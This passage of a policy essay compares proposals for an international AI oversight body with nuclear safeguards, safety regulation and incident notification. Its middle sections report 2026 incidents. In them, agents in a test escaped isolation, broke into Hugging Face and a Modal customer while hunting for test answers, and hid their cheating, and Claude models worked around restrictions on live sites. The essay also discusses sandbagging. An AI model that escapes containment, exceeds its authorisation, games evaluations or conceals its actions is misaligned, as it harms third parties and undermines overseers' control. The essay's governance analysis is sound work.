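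The organisation would act mainly by controlling application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which customers' software sends requests to a model on a company's computers. It would license and register the APIs that give access to high-risk models. It could punish a breach by removing an API from the register, revoking access keys or publicly naming the offender. Approved APIs might use a special internet domain, ".aiapi", so that customers could recognise them.

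These penalties could take effect quickly because they would not need a UN Security Council vote. But the company that runs a model issues its access keys, so the organisation could revoke them only with the company's help. Bayer acknowledges that developers could use unregistered APIs or run a model in a closed system. A secret military model would be in a closed system from the start. The organisation would therefore be poor at catching a state that cheats, though it might do better against dangerous customers. Its duty to reduce risks before a model's release is safety work.

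The three proposals that involve safety assessment compare as follows:

| | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues | Bayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object controlled | Advanced chips and frontier training runs | Models above a training threshold, civilian or military | Online access to high-risk models |
| International powers | Set standards, monitor compliance, eventually inspect data centres | Set the threshold and audit models through a network of institutes; possibly inspect hardware | License and register APIs; respond to crises |
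| Left to states | Licensing of companies and models | Enforcement, including pauses | Privacy, bias, market rules and other matters short of catastrophe |
| Leading AI powers | United States in, China probably out | Both must join | EU brings the two sides together |
| Response to a breach | Members stop selling the country advanced chips | The government pauses development | Loss of registration and access, public naming |
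| Safety assessment | Yes, through common standards for testing | Yes, as a treaty duty | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

### What Altman and OpenAI asked for

Sam Altman returned to the comparison with the IAEA at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”* (Kalak, 2026) reports that he proposed an international organisation to coordinate risk assessment and transparency in the development of powerful AI. He listed biosecurity, automated threats and the effect on jobs as problems that needed collective effort. He also warned against concentrating the technology in one company or country.

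OpenAI's 2023 proposal included inspections and limits on deployment, but Kalak mentions neither in the New Delhi speech. Assessing risks is mainly the work of a safety regulator, and neither nuclear safeguards nor nuclear safety regulation deals with jobs.

In May OpenAI backed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the body would likely develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. The body could also give rival governments a place to talk. Again, the article mentions no inspectors or penalties.

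Altman and OpenAI were therefore asking for something closer to the IAEA's safety work (standards, advice and shared information) than to its safeguards. Membership for China is an important improvement on a club of American allies. But American leadership alone may keep China away, since Beijing has called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

### Doubts from Vienna and Moscow

In an interview on 7 July 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi doubted that anyone could cover what was happening with AI in Russia, China and the United States under one system and honestly claim to be governing it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, in which officials would work with leading companies to get minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom. RIA Novosti's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), describes him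 as opposing global control of AI, but in the quoted remarks he mostly questions whether it is possible.

Grossi's opinion deserves attention because few people know more about running an inspectorate. His example is less helpful because Rosatom is Russia's state nuclear corporation, so dealing with it is close to dealing with the Russian government, whereas private investors own much of OpenAI and Anthropic. In addition, the IAEA's safeguards agreements bind governments. Guarantees from companies could be a good start on safety, but they would not cover a model that a government built for itself.

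In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called an AI version of the IAEA unlikely. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports this as his own assessment, not as government policy. He thought verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible because governments may keep advanced work secret, the technology has huge numbers of users, and it spreads quickly into other systems.

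Those are strong objections to policing everyone who uses AI. They matter less for an agreement about large data centres, which have few owners and are visible from space. Secrecy is still a problem, but the IAEA has faced the same problem since Iraq's hidden nuclear programme was discovered.

### Calls at the United Nations

In September 2026 Ivonne Baki, a candidate for UN Secretary-General nominated by Tonga, called for the world to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. Baki, also known as Ivonne A-Baki, is a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon. Massoud (2026), in *UN secretary general candidate Ivonne Baki calls for Security Council overhaul*, identifies her as Ecuador's former ambassador to the United States.

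In an AFP interview carried in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a candidate to lead the UN said that the American and Chinese presidents should cooperate on AI instead of competing. She did not describe inspectors, a treaty or a division between security and safety. Nuclear weapons are an odd model for regulating AI companies, because the NPT leaves the five recognised nuclear powers' arsenals uninspected.

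Neither Baki nor Grossi, another candidate, seemed likely to get the job. Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the Security Council's tenth straw poll, with two other candidates tied for second.

António Guterres, the outgoing Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He cited nuclear energy, along with aviation and medicine, as a technology that people trust because governments hold its makers to account. National safety regulators do most of that for nuclear energy, so Guterres was asking for international oversight of something that the nuclear field leaves largely to states.

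### Arguments for a narrow mandate

Bayer argues for a small organisation because governments should find it easier to agree on a narrow mandate. China's rules for chatbots protect "core socialist values", while American officials have complained that AI safety rules can be a cover for censorship. A body that had to reconcile these positions might never be set up. But almost every government would object to a model that escaped its developer or helped terrorists make a biological weapon.

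This is a good argument for leaving out political speech, privacy and bias, but not for leaving out accidents, since governments also agree that they do not want AI to go out of control. A treaty confined to security might even be harder to negotiate than a broader one, because it requires states to admit inspectors who suspect them of cheating.

A body with a narrow mandate would also intrude less. Scholefield and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's safety culture, meaning the attitudes that lead staff to put safety first. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees, but only at the host government's invitation. A government might reasonably refuse to let a rival's officials question the engineers at its most advanced AI company about their work.

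The best reason for a narrow mandate is probably that it allows clearer tests of compliance. Scholefield and colleagues point out that Britain's AI institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but one that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous, because making a weapon also takes practical skill.

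If a treaty required a pause after a high score, the developer's government could object that the score proved nothing. Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a controlled trial in which novices attempted the relevant laboratory work with and without the model. Establishing that a chip is missing is much simpler than running such a trial, which takes time and money and could still leave two governments arguing about the result.

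### Mandates that grow

Governments may suspect that a body confined to security will later expand its remit. Bayer expects the proposed organisation to eventually add branches for ethics, human rights or data governance. Belfield treats growth as an advantage, noting that the IAEA began with limited rules for small reactors and took years to develop its comprehensive inspections. The same history could make governments that dislike outside scrutiny wary of even a limited body.

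The IAEA's history should ease that government's fears, because the agency's safeguards grew more intrusive only with states' consent and never expanded into regulating reactor safety. AI could be different, because inspectors who test models for forbidden abilities would already have much of what they need to judge safety.

### False assurance

Miles Brundage, who later led the proposal to audit AI companies for safety and security together, supports an IAEA for AI but doubts that it would prevent a crisis. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in 2025 during the bombing of Iran, he writes that such a body would need access to the largest data centres and all sides' trust that it reports only facts. The IAEA largely had comparable access and trust in Iran, he argues, and hardly anyone disputed its main findings, but this did not prevent the bombing.

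One reason he gives is that common rules tend to cover only what every government already opposes. A state could obey them all and still alarm its neighbours. Inspectors would accurately report no breach, and people who had not read the agreement might conclude that there was no danger.

He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could see large-scale enrichment in Iran more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments reportedly disagreed about whether they had. In AI, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but Brundage expects the top hundred to be much harder and the top thousand harder still. Inspectors might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature because it was slowing automated AI research.

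That example applies especially to a body confined to security. The chips would all be in their racks and the training run would be within its limit, so the inspectorate could report no violations on the day the company became most dangerous. It may be enough for the inspectorate to publish a list of what it had not checked alongside its findings. The IAEA already makes a similar distinction when it says that a state's *declared* material is in peaceful use without vouching for the rest.

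Brundage's own version of the body would go well beyond security, because it would also audit AI systems against safety standards. He credits the IAEA with helping to avoid another accident on the scale of Chernobyl. This gives the agency too much credit, since it does not regulate reactors, and Fukushima received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international accident scale.

### The strongest need inspection most

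The NPT's exemption of the five recognised nuclear powers from mandatory inspection made some sense in a treaty meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The most dangerous AI systems, however, are likely to appear first in the United States or China, so an AI agreement that exempted those two countries would leave out the places where inspection matters most.

The leading countries could also break an agreement fastest. In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout time" is how long a state would need to make a weapon once it decided to. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at about a year. Brundage warns that in AI it might be hours or even seconds for some important changes, though he thinks the most dangerous activities may take months.

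For a forbidden training run, the time depends mainly on how many chips a country has. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example needed about 2.9 million chip-days, so:

breakout time = 2.9 million chip-days ÷ number of chips

| Chips available | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days |

These figures assume the chips work together without any loss of speed, so a real run on a million chips would take longer. But the gap between countries with many chips and countries with few would remain. The NPT requires a state to give three months' notice before it withdraws. At the speeds in the table, a country with a million chips could complete about 30 such runs in that time, while a country with 10,000 could not finish one.

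Punishing a leading country would also be difficult. The threat of losing access to chips is serious for a country that imports them, but less so for the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. In theory the Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines and Taiwan could refuse to manufacture American designs. But Belfield, discussing whether allies could run a project without the United States, points out that those in East Asia depend on American protection against China. They would be unlikely to risk that protection over a breach of an AI treaty. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so China would have less to lose from another embargo than a country with full access.

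Arms control between the United States and Russia may be a better precedent for this part of the problem than the IAEA. Under the START treaties, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, each country inspected the other. Neither needed the Security Council to punish a breach, because the injured side could stop complying too. Belfield briefly suggests "a new START for AI" as a further institution, with devices that show whether a rival is complying without exposing its secrets. Such an arrangement would suit two countries of roughly equal strength that each gain from the other's restraint.

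An agreement between the United States and China would also last only as long as both wanted it. Inspections under New START, the most recent nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Other countries would have no inspectors of their own and have to rely on what Washington and Beijing chose to tell them. They might reasonably want an international body to take part, especially if a failure in either country could harm them.

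## 2026: AI agents cause harm across borders and test the line between accident and diversion

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September. If nobody ordered it, it would count as an accident under the nuclear division of work, and the United States would be responsible for preventing the next one. That would be uncomfortable for Australia, which does not regulate how OpenAI supervises its agents in the United States.

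### Who was harmed and who found out

The best-documented case came a month later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. No employee told the agents to do this. They were looking for answers to the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores.

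One OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage in a company system, and security staff closed some of the routes and restarted the tests. The managers leading that response did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages. On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an AI agent in its systems. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

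CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in late July that OpenAI apparently had not known about the escape until Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI's August account is worse in one respect, because some of its staff had known part of the story for seven weeks. Sabin wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The warning from Davis-Besse that never reached Three Mile Island had to pass between companies, whereas OpenAI's staff already had some of the information.

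Anthropic had smaller incidents, and more of them involved governments. On 9 October, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports* (Schlangen, 2026) reports that an agent Anthropic was testing submitted 20 spurious applications for US visas in May and August. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

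| Incident | Harm | Where | When it happened | When the victim learned of the AI company's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Control of servers, loss of some private data | Two companies based in the United States | From 11 July | By 21 July, about ten days later |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | Breach of a government system, with minor direct effects | Australia | June | September, at least two months later |
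| Claude on a Philadelphia police website | A false tip about unsolved murders, which ended up marked as spam | United States | July | About two months later |

The Australian prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

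Only the Australian incident clearly crossed a national border. The agents at Hugging Face took credentials from servers in four cloud regions, but the two companies are American, and so were the police and the visa system. The other incidents still matter to foreign governments, because an agent looking for test answers could end up on a server in any country.

### A duty to report what nobody has noticed

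The 1986 notification convention requires a state to report a nuclear accident "forthwith" if the fallout may reach other countries. Hugging Face waited about ten days to hear from OpenAI, and Australia waited more than eight weeks, compared with the 68 hours that passed before Moscow's statement on Chernobyl.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Soviet officials denied an accident they knew about, whereas OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach about a day after making the connection. OpenAI was slower to notice its involvement than to disclose it. Fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden without Moscow's cooperation, but an intruding agent may not trigger any, and a victim who notices it may not know whose it is. A duty to report quickly would therefore have achieved little at OpenAI without a duty to monitor agents closely.

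A direct copy of the convention would have other gaps. The convention binds states, but the US government may not know about a test inside a private company. The state that had the accident is also the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report, so the US government could have decided that a breach with minor effects did not qualify and not told Australia. A better rule for AI would set a reporting deadline that runs from when the developer detects the problem, cover any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's systems, and require the developer to tell the victim directly.

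### The UN panel's brief

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members published their first brief, about the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September 2026. They drew on the two companies' disclosures and a separate investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They found that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

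The brief defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. All three were present in the summer. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards designed today might not work against agents that understand them.

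Two findings from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI bear directly on the division between international nuclear safeguards and national safety regulation. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), raises the possibility that AI safety now concerns the shared security of states and not only the way companies are run. Its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a good argument for sharing reports internationally even if every regulator is competent and honest. Nuclear operators accepted the same argument when they began to exchange reports of mishaps.

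The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but recommended none. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, so its annual reports will leave out the systems governments are most likely to hide from one another.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel presented a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. They think talk of losing control distracts from corporate liability, a proven tool. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward also rejected the idea of an agent "running amok", saying that OpenAI gave the agent a task and the agent cheated.

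The critics have a point about OpenAI, which ran the tests with reduced safeguards and had evidence in May that its agents were getting out. But OpenAI's own account describes both careless supervision and misbehaving agents, and one explanation doesn't rule out the other. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on. Making the company liable would give it a reason to supervise such agents better, but liability alone would not give its engineers a way to train agents to stop in such cases.

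### Five cases

Nuclear oversight separates diversion from accidents largely by intent. Here is how five kinds of AI failure fit:

| Case | Who intended it | Nuclear category | Who would handle it under the nuclear division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government secretly trains a model that an agreement forbids | The government | Diversion | International inspectors |
| A thief copies a model's weights | The thief | Neither, since theft belongs to nuclear security | The state where the theft took place |
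| A licensed agent damages a foreign system | Nobody | Accident | The developer's state |
| A licensed system gets beyond its developer's control | Nobody, at least at first | Accident, but the operator cannot end it | The developer's state, if it can |
| A chatbot harms a user in the developer's own country | Nobody | Accident | The developer's state |

The nuclear model fits the secret training run and the chatbot best. A government that trains a forbidden model has a reason to lie about it, so other countries need inspectors of their own. When a chatbot gives a local user dangerous medical advice, the user can complain to the government that regulates the developer, and other countries have little at stake.

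The theft of model weights is neither an accident nor diversion, because the person who acts deliberately is an outsider. In the nuclear field, each state is responsible for dealing with theft and has a duty to help recover the material, but recovering a computer file achieves little if the thief has made copies. A government could also stage a theft to pass a model to an ally, which would be diversion.

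When an agent damages a foreign system, the damage is by definition an accident, and the breach at Hugging Face is a close domestic parallel. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that there was no human in the loop, nobody intended it and it did real harm. Yet the agents' actions also look rather like diversion. They took computing power meant for a permitted test, used it for something forbidden and tried to hide their cheating. The difference is that no government or company decided to do this. Safeguards work partly by making a government fear discovery. That threat has no obvious effect on an agent, but it might make a government supervise its developers more strictly, which is the purpose of safety rules.

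The categories of accident and diversion are hardest to apply to a system beyond its developer's control. Fortune (2026) points out that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and cut off its access. A model that nobody could find or switch off would be a different and harder problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* credits the economist Samuel Hammond with a similar distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a rogue one that has left its servers and is evading control. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense for several days, because its staff did not know what the agents were doing, but it regained control once they found out.

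A nuclear regulator can order a damaged reactor's owner to shut it down and repair it. The owner may fail, as at Chernobyl, but everyone knows where the reactor is. If an AI system escapes, nobody might be able to carry out such an order, and the system might be running on computers in several other countries. Those countries would have to find and stop it themselves, probably using information that only the developer has.

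The home government's conduct could also change whether a case counts as an accident or a diversion. Suppose it learned that an escaped system was damaging a rival's networks and chose to say nothing, even though it had the means to help. The escape would still be an accident, but the government would be deliberately concealing what it knew. The rival could hardly tell this from an operation the government had ordered.

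### When prevention costs one country and helps many

The self-interest that is supposed to make governments prevent accidents is already too weak for radiation that crosses borders, and it is weaker still for an agent that can reach any computer on the internet. Suppose a safety measure costs a country $5 billion a year and reduces the expected loss from AI accidents by $10 billion a year worldwide. The world gains $5 billion. But if the country would suffer only a quarter of the loss, its own saving is:

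0.25 × $10 billion = $2.5 billion

A government that counted only its own costs and losses would decline the measure. It would need one that saved the world more than $5 billion ÷ 0.25 = $20 billion a year. Some arrangements would change its decision:

| Arrangement | Cost to the country | Saving to the country | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts alone | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Declines |
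| Other countries contribute $3 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | Accepts |
| Rivals adopt the same rule, which removes $3 billion in lost business | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | Accepts |
| Foreign victims can recover all their losses from its developers | $5 billion | $10 billion | Accepts |

Other countries could afford the contribution, since the measure would save them $7.5 billion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rested on a similar exchange. But few governments seem likely to pay the United States or China to be careful, because both are rich and have a strong interest in leading.

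A common rule looks more realistic, because much of what discourages caution is the fear that a competitor will be less cautious. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says companies have little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally, which he calls "the fundamental dilemma." But in the example, a country that secretly ignored the common rule would win business from those that followed it, so even a rule about accidents might need inspectors to catch deliberate cheating.

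Liability, which Tucker and colleagues favour, makes the developer pay for harm abroad as well as at home. It should work for breaches like those of 2026, if foreign victims can sue and prove whose agent was responsible. It would work less well for a disaster that cost more than the developer was worth, since no court could collect the difference.

### Was the harm too small to matter?

The incidents so far have done little damage. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, the Philadelphia police received one false tip, and the 20 spurious visa applications posed little threat to American sovereignty. A treaty with inspectors would be an expensive response to harm on this scale.

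Governments and companies also have strong reasons of their own to prevent something worse. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, delayed its most advanced training runs, and put more computing power into monitoring its agents. Those are costly steps, and no foreign inspector had to order them. For a true catastrophe, even a purely selfish government might have reason enough. If a disaster would cost one country $10 trillion, a measure that cuts the yearly chance by a tenth of a percentage point saves it:

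0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The country should then pay the $5 billion even if it ignores harm to foreigners. But if its officials believe the measure cuts the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected saving is $1 billion and they will decline. For the worst disasters, what governments believe about the probability may therefore matter more than how much of the harm falls abroad. The UN panel does not address probability, which makes it easier for governments to believe whatever suits them.

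The small amount of damage at Hugging Face is also only modestly reassuring. The agents gained administrator access to parts of its systems but were looking for test answers, and agents with another aim could have done more damage with the same access. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported a common view in July that the best open models were three to six months behind. Users of open models can sometimes remove the guardrails, and no company can quarantine a model that anyone can download.

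### Where to move the boundary

One remedy is to **treat loss of control as a security matter**. An international body could then ask, before any harm occurs, how a developer contains its agents, and governments could raise a failure at the UN Security Council. *Agentic AI and International Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, gives the idea some support by examining AI agents as a risk to international peace. The idea also fits what national testers already do, since the same tests can reveal both hacking ability and disobedience.

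The objection is that security inspectors look for people who are hiding something, whereas OpenAI's managers had not noticed what their agents were doing before the breach at Hugging Face. An inspector who counted chips would have found them all in their racks, apparently running a test the company had authorised. Companies would also be less candid if a report could put their country in breach of a treaty. Under such a rule, OpenAI might not have gone public within about a day of tracing the break-in to its own agents.

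Another is to **make accident rules international above a danger threshold**. Chinese and Western scientists proposed something similar at a 2024 meeting in Venice, which Gardels describes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They wanted an international body to ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including registering models and setting "tripwires". Developers would show their own governments that a system would not cross agreed red lines, such as copying itself without permission or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

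Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the chance of harm is low. A state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. The international body might eventually verify that states enforced these rules, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

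This addresses the cost problem most directly, because rival countries would have to take the same expensive precautions. It also leaves national regulators in closest contact with developers. Its weakness is the threshold. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was for internal research only, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that European rules may not cover it. A threshold that applied only at release would not have covered it either. A threshold based on ability would probably have excluded Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false tip to the police, though perhaps an international body can accept that.

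Models may also deliberately do badly on tests when they detect that they are being evaluated, which CNAS describes as "sandbagging". Warning levels based on what agents have actually done could help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes a scale from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. But in the institute's 2025 exercises, which simulated a loss of control at a leading AI company, monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. It might therefore be too late to convene a committee once an incident had reached a high level.

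The most modest option is to **keep safety regulation national but make notification and inspection binding**. A developer would have to report serious incidents to its government and to the victims by a fixed deadline. Its national regulator would have to inspect the company and share the findings with the affected countries. The United States and China would have to concede less than they would under foreign inspection, and Australia would have had a right to know about the Medicare breach.

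Aviation has had binding rules of this kind for decades, and states still neglect them. In Lampert's *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (2026), an executive of the airline association IATA said that national agencies publish final reports on only about half the accidents they investigate under international rules. AI incidents are easier to hide than plane crashes, which happen in public and which governments have little commercial reason to keep secret. Companies may also fear lawsuits if they report AI incidents, which is why Schlangen's work on legal protection for such reports matters. Notification also doesn't change the earlier calculation, since a country that finds prevention too expensive can report every accident promptly and go on having them.

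Governments could still adopt notification first without ruling out the rest. After Chernobyl they negotiated the notification treaty in four months, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety took until 1994. Incident reports would also show whether a common threshold covered the right models, which nobody can know from a handful of cases that companies disclosed. The argument for starting with a security body is weaker, unless governments begin to use supposed accidents as cover for attacks.

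### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain chairs the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
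- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The compact is much closer to the Convention on Nuclear Safety than to safeguards. Its central concern is a system that its makers cannot control, which in nuclear terms is an accident. The announcement does not list items for inspectors to count, grant a right to enter data centres or set a penalty. The promise to report incidents resembles the 1986 notification treaty, and only the mention of bad actors relates to nuclear security. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, much as the IAEA sends safety experts to governments that ask for them.

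A G20 declaration could end up weaker than the nuclear convention, which is at least a treaty that requires regular national reports. The G20 has no permanent staff, and its leaders' declarations are not legally binding. The nearest nuclear precedent is the Vienna Declaration of 2015, which every party accepted partly because it did not oblige any of them to refit an old reactor.

The compact's strength will depend on details still to come. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The term "independent experts" could mean auditors hired by a company, a national regulator or a team from several countries. Only a multinational team with a right of entry would come close to nuclear safeguards. A reporting deadline would also help. Britain's cybersecurity bill would require operators of essential services to report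 serious attacks within 24 hours, whereas the compact so far calls only for developers to report quickly.

A state that promises in 2027 to keep humans in control of AI may be promising something that its best engineers do not yet know how to do. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. By contrast, engineers knew how to build a safer reactor when governments signed the nuclear convention, even if some owners did not want to pay for it.

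Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 includes both, so it avoids the main weakness of a group of American allies, which would leave out China. But either country can block a G20 agreement it dislikes. The countries with the most reactors joined the nuclear convention because it let them regulate themselves, and Britain will be tempted to offer the United States and China the same terms on AI.

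Britain has also chosen to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The nuclear convention requires each country to have its own safety law and regulator. Britain would be asking other governments to guarantee independent checks on frontier developers that its own law does not yet require.
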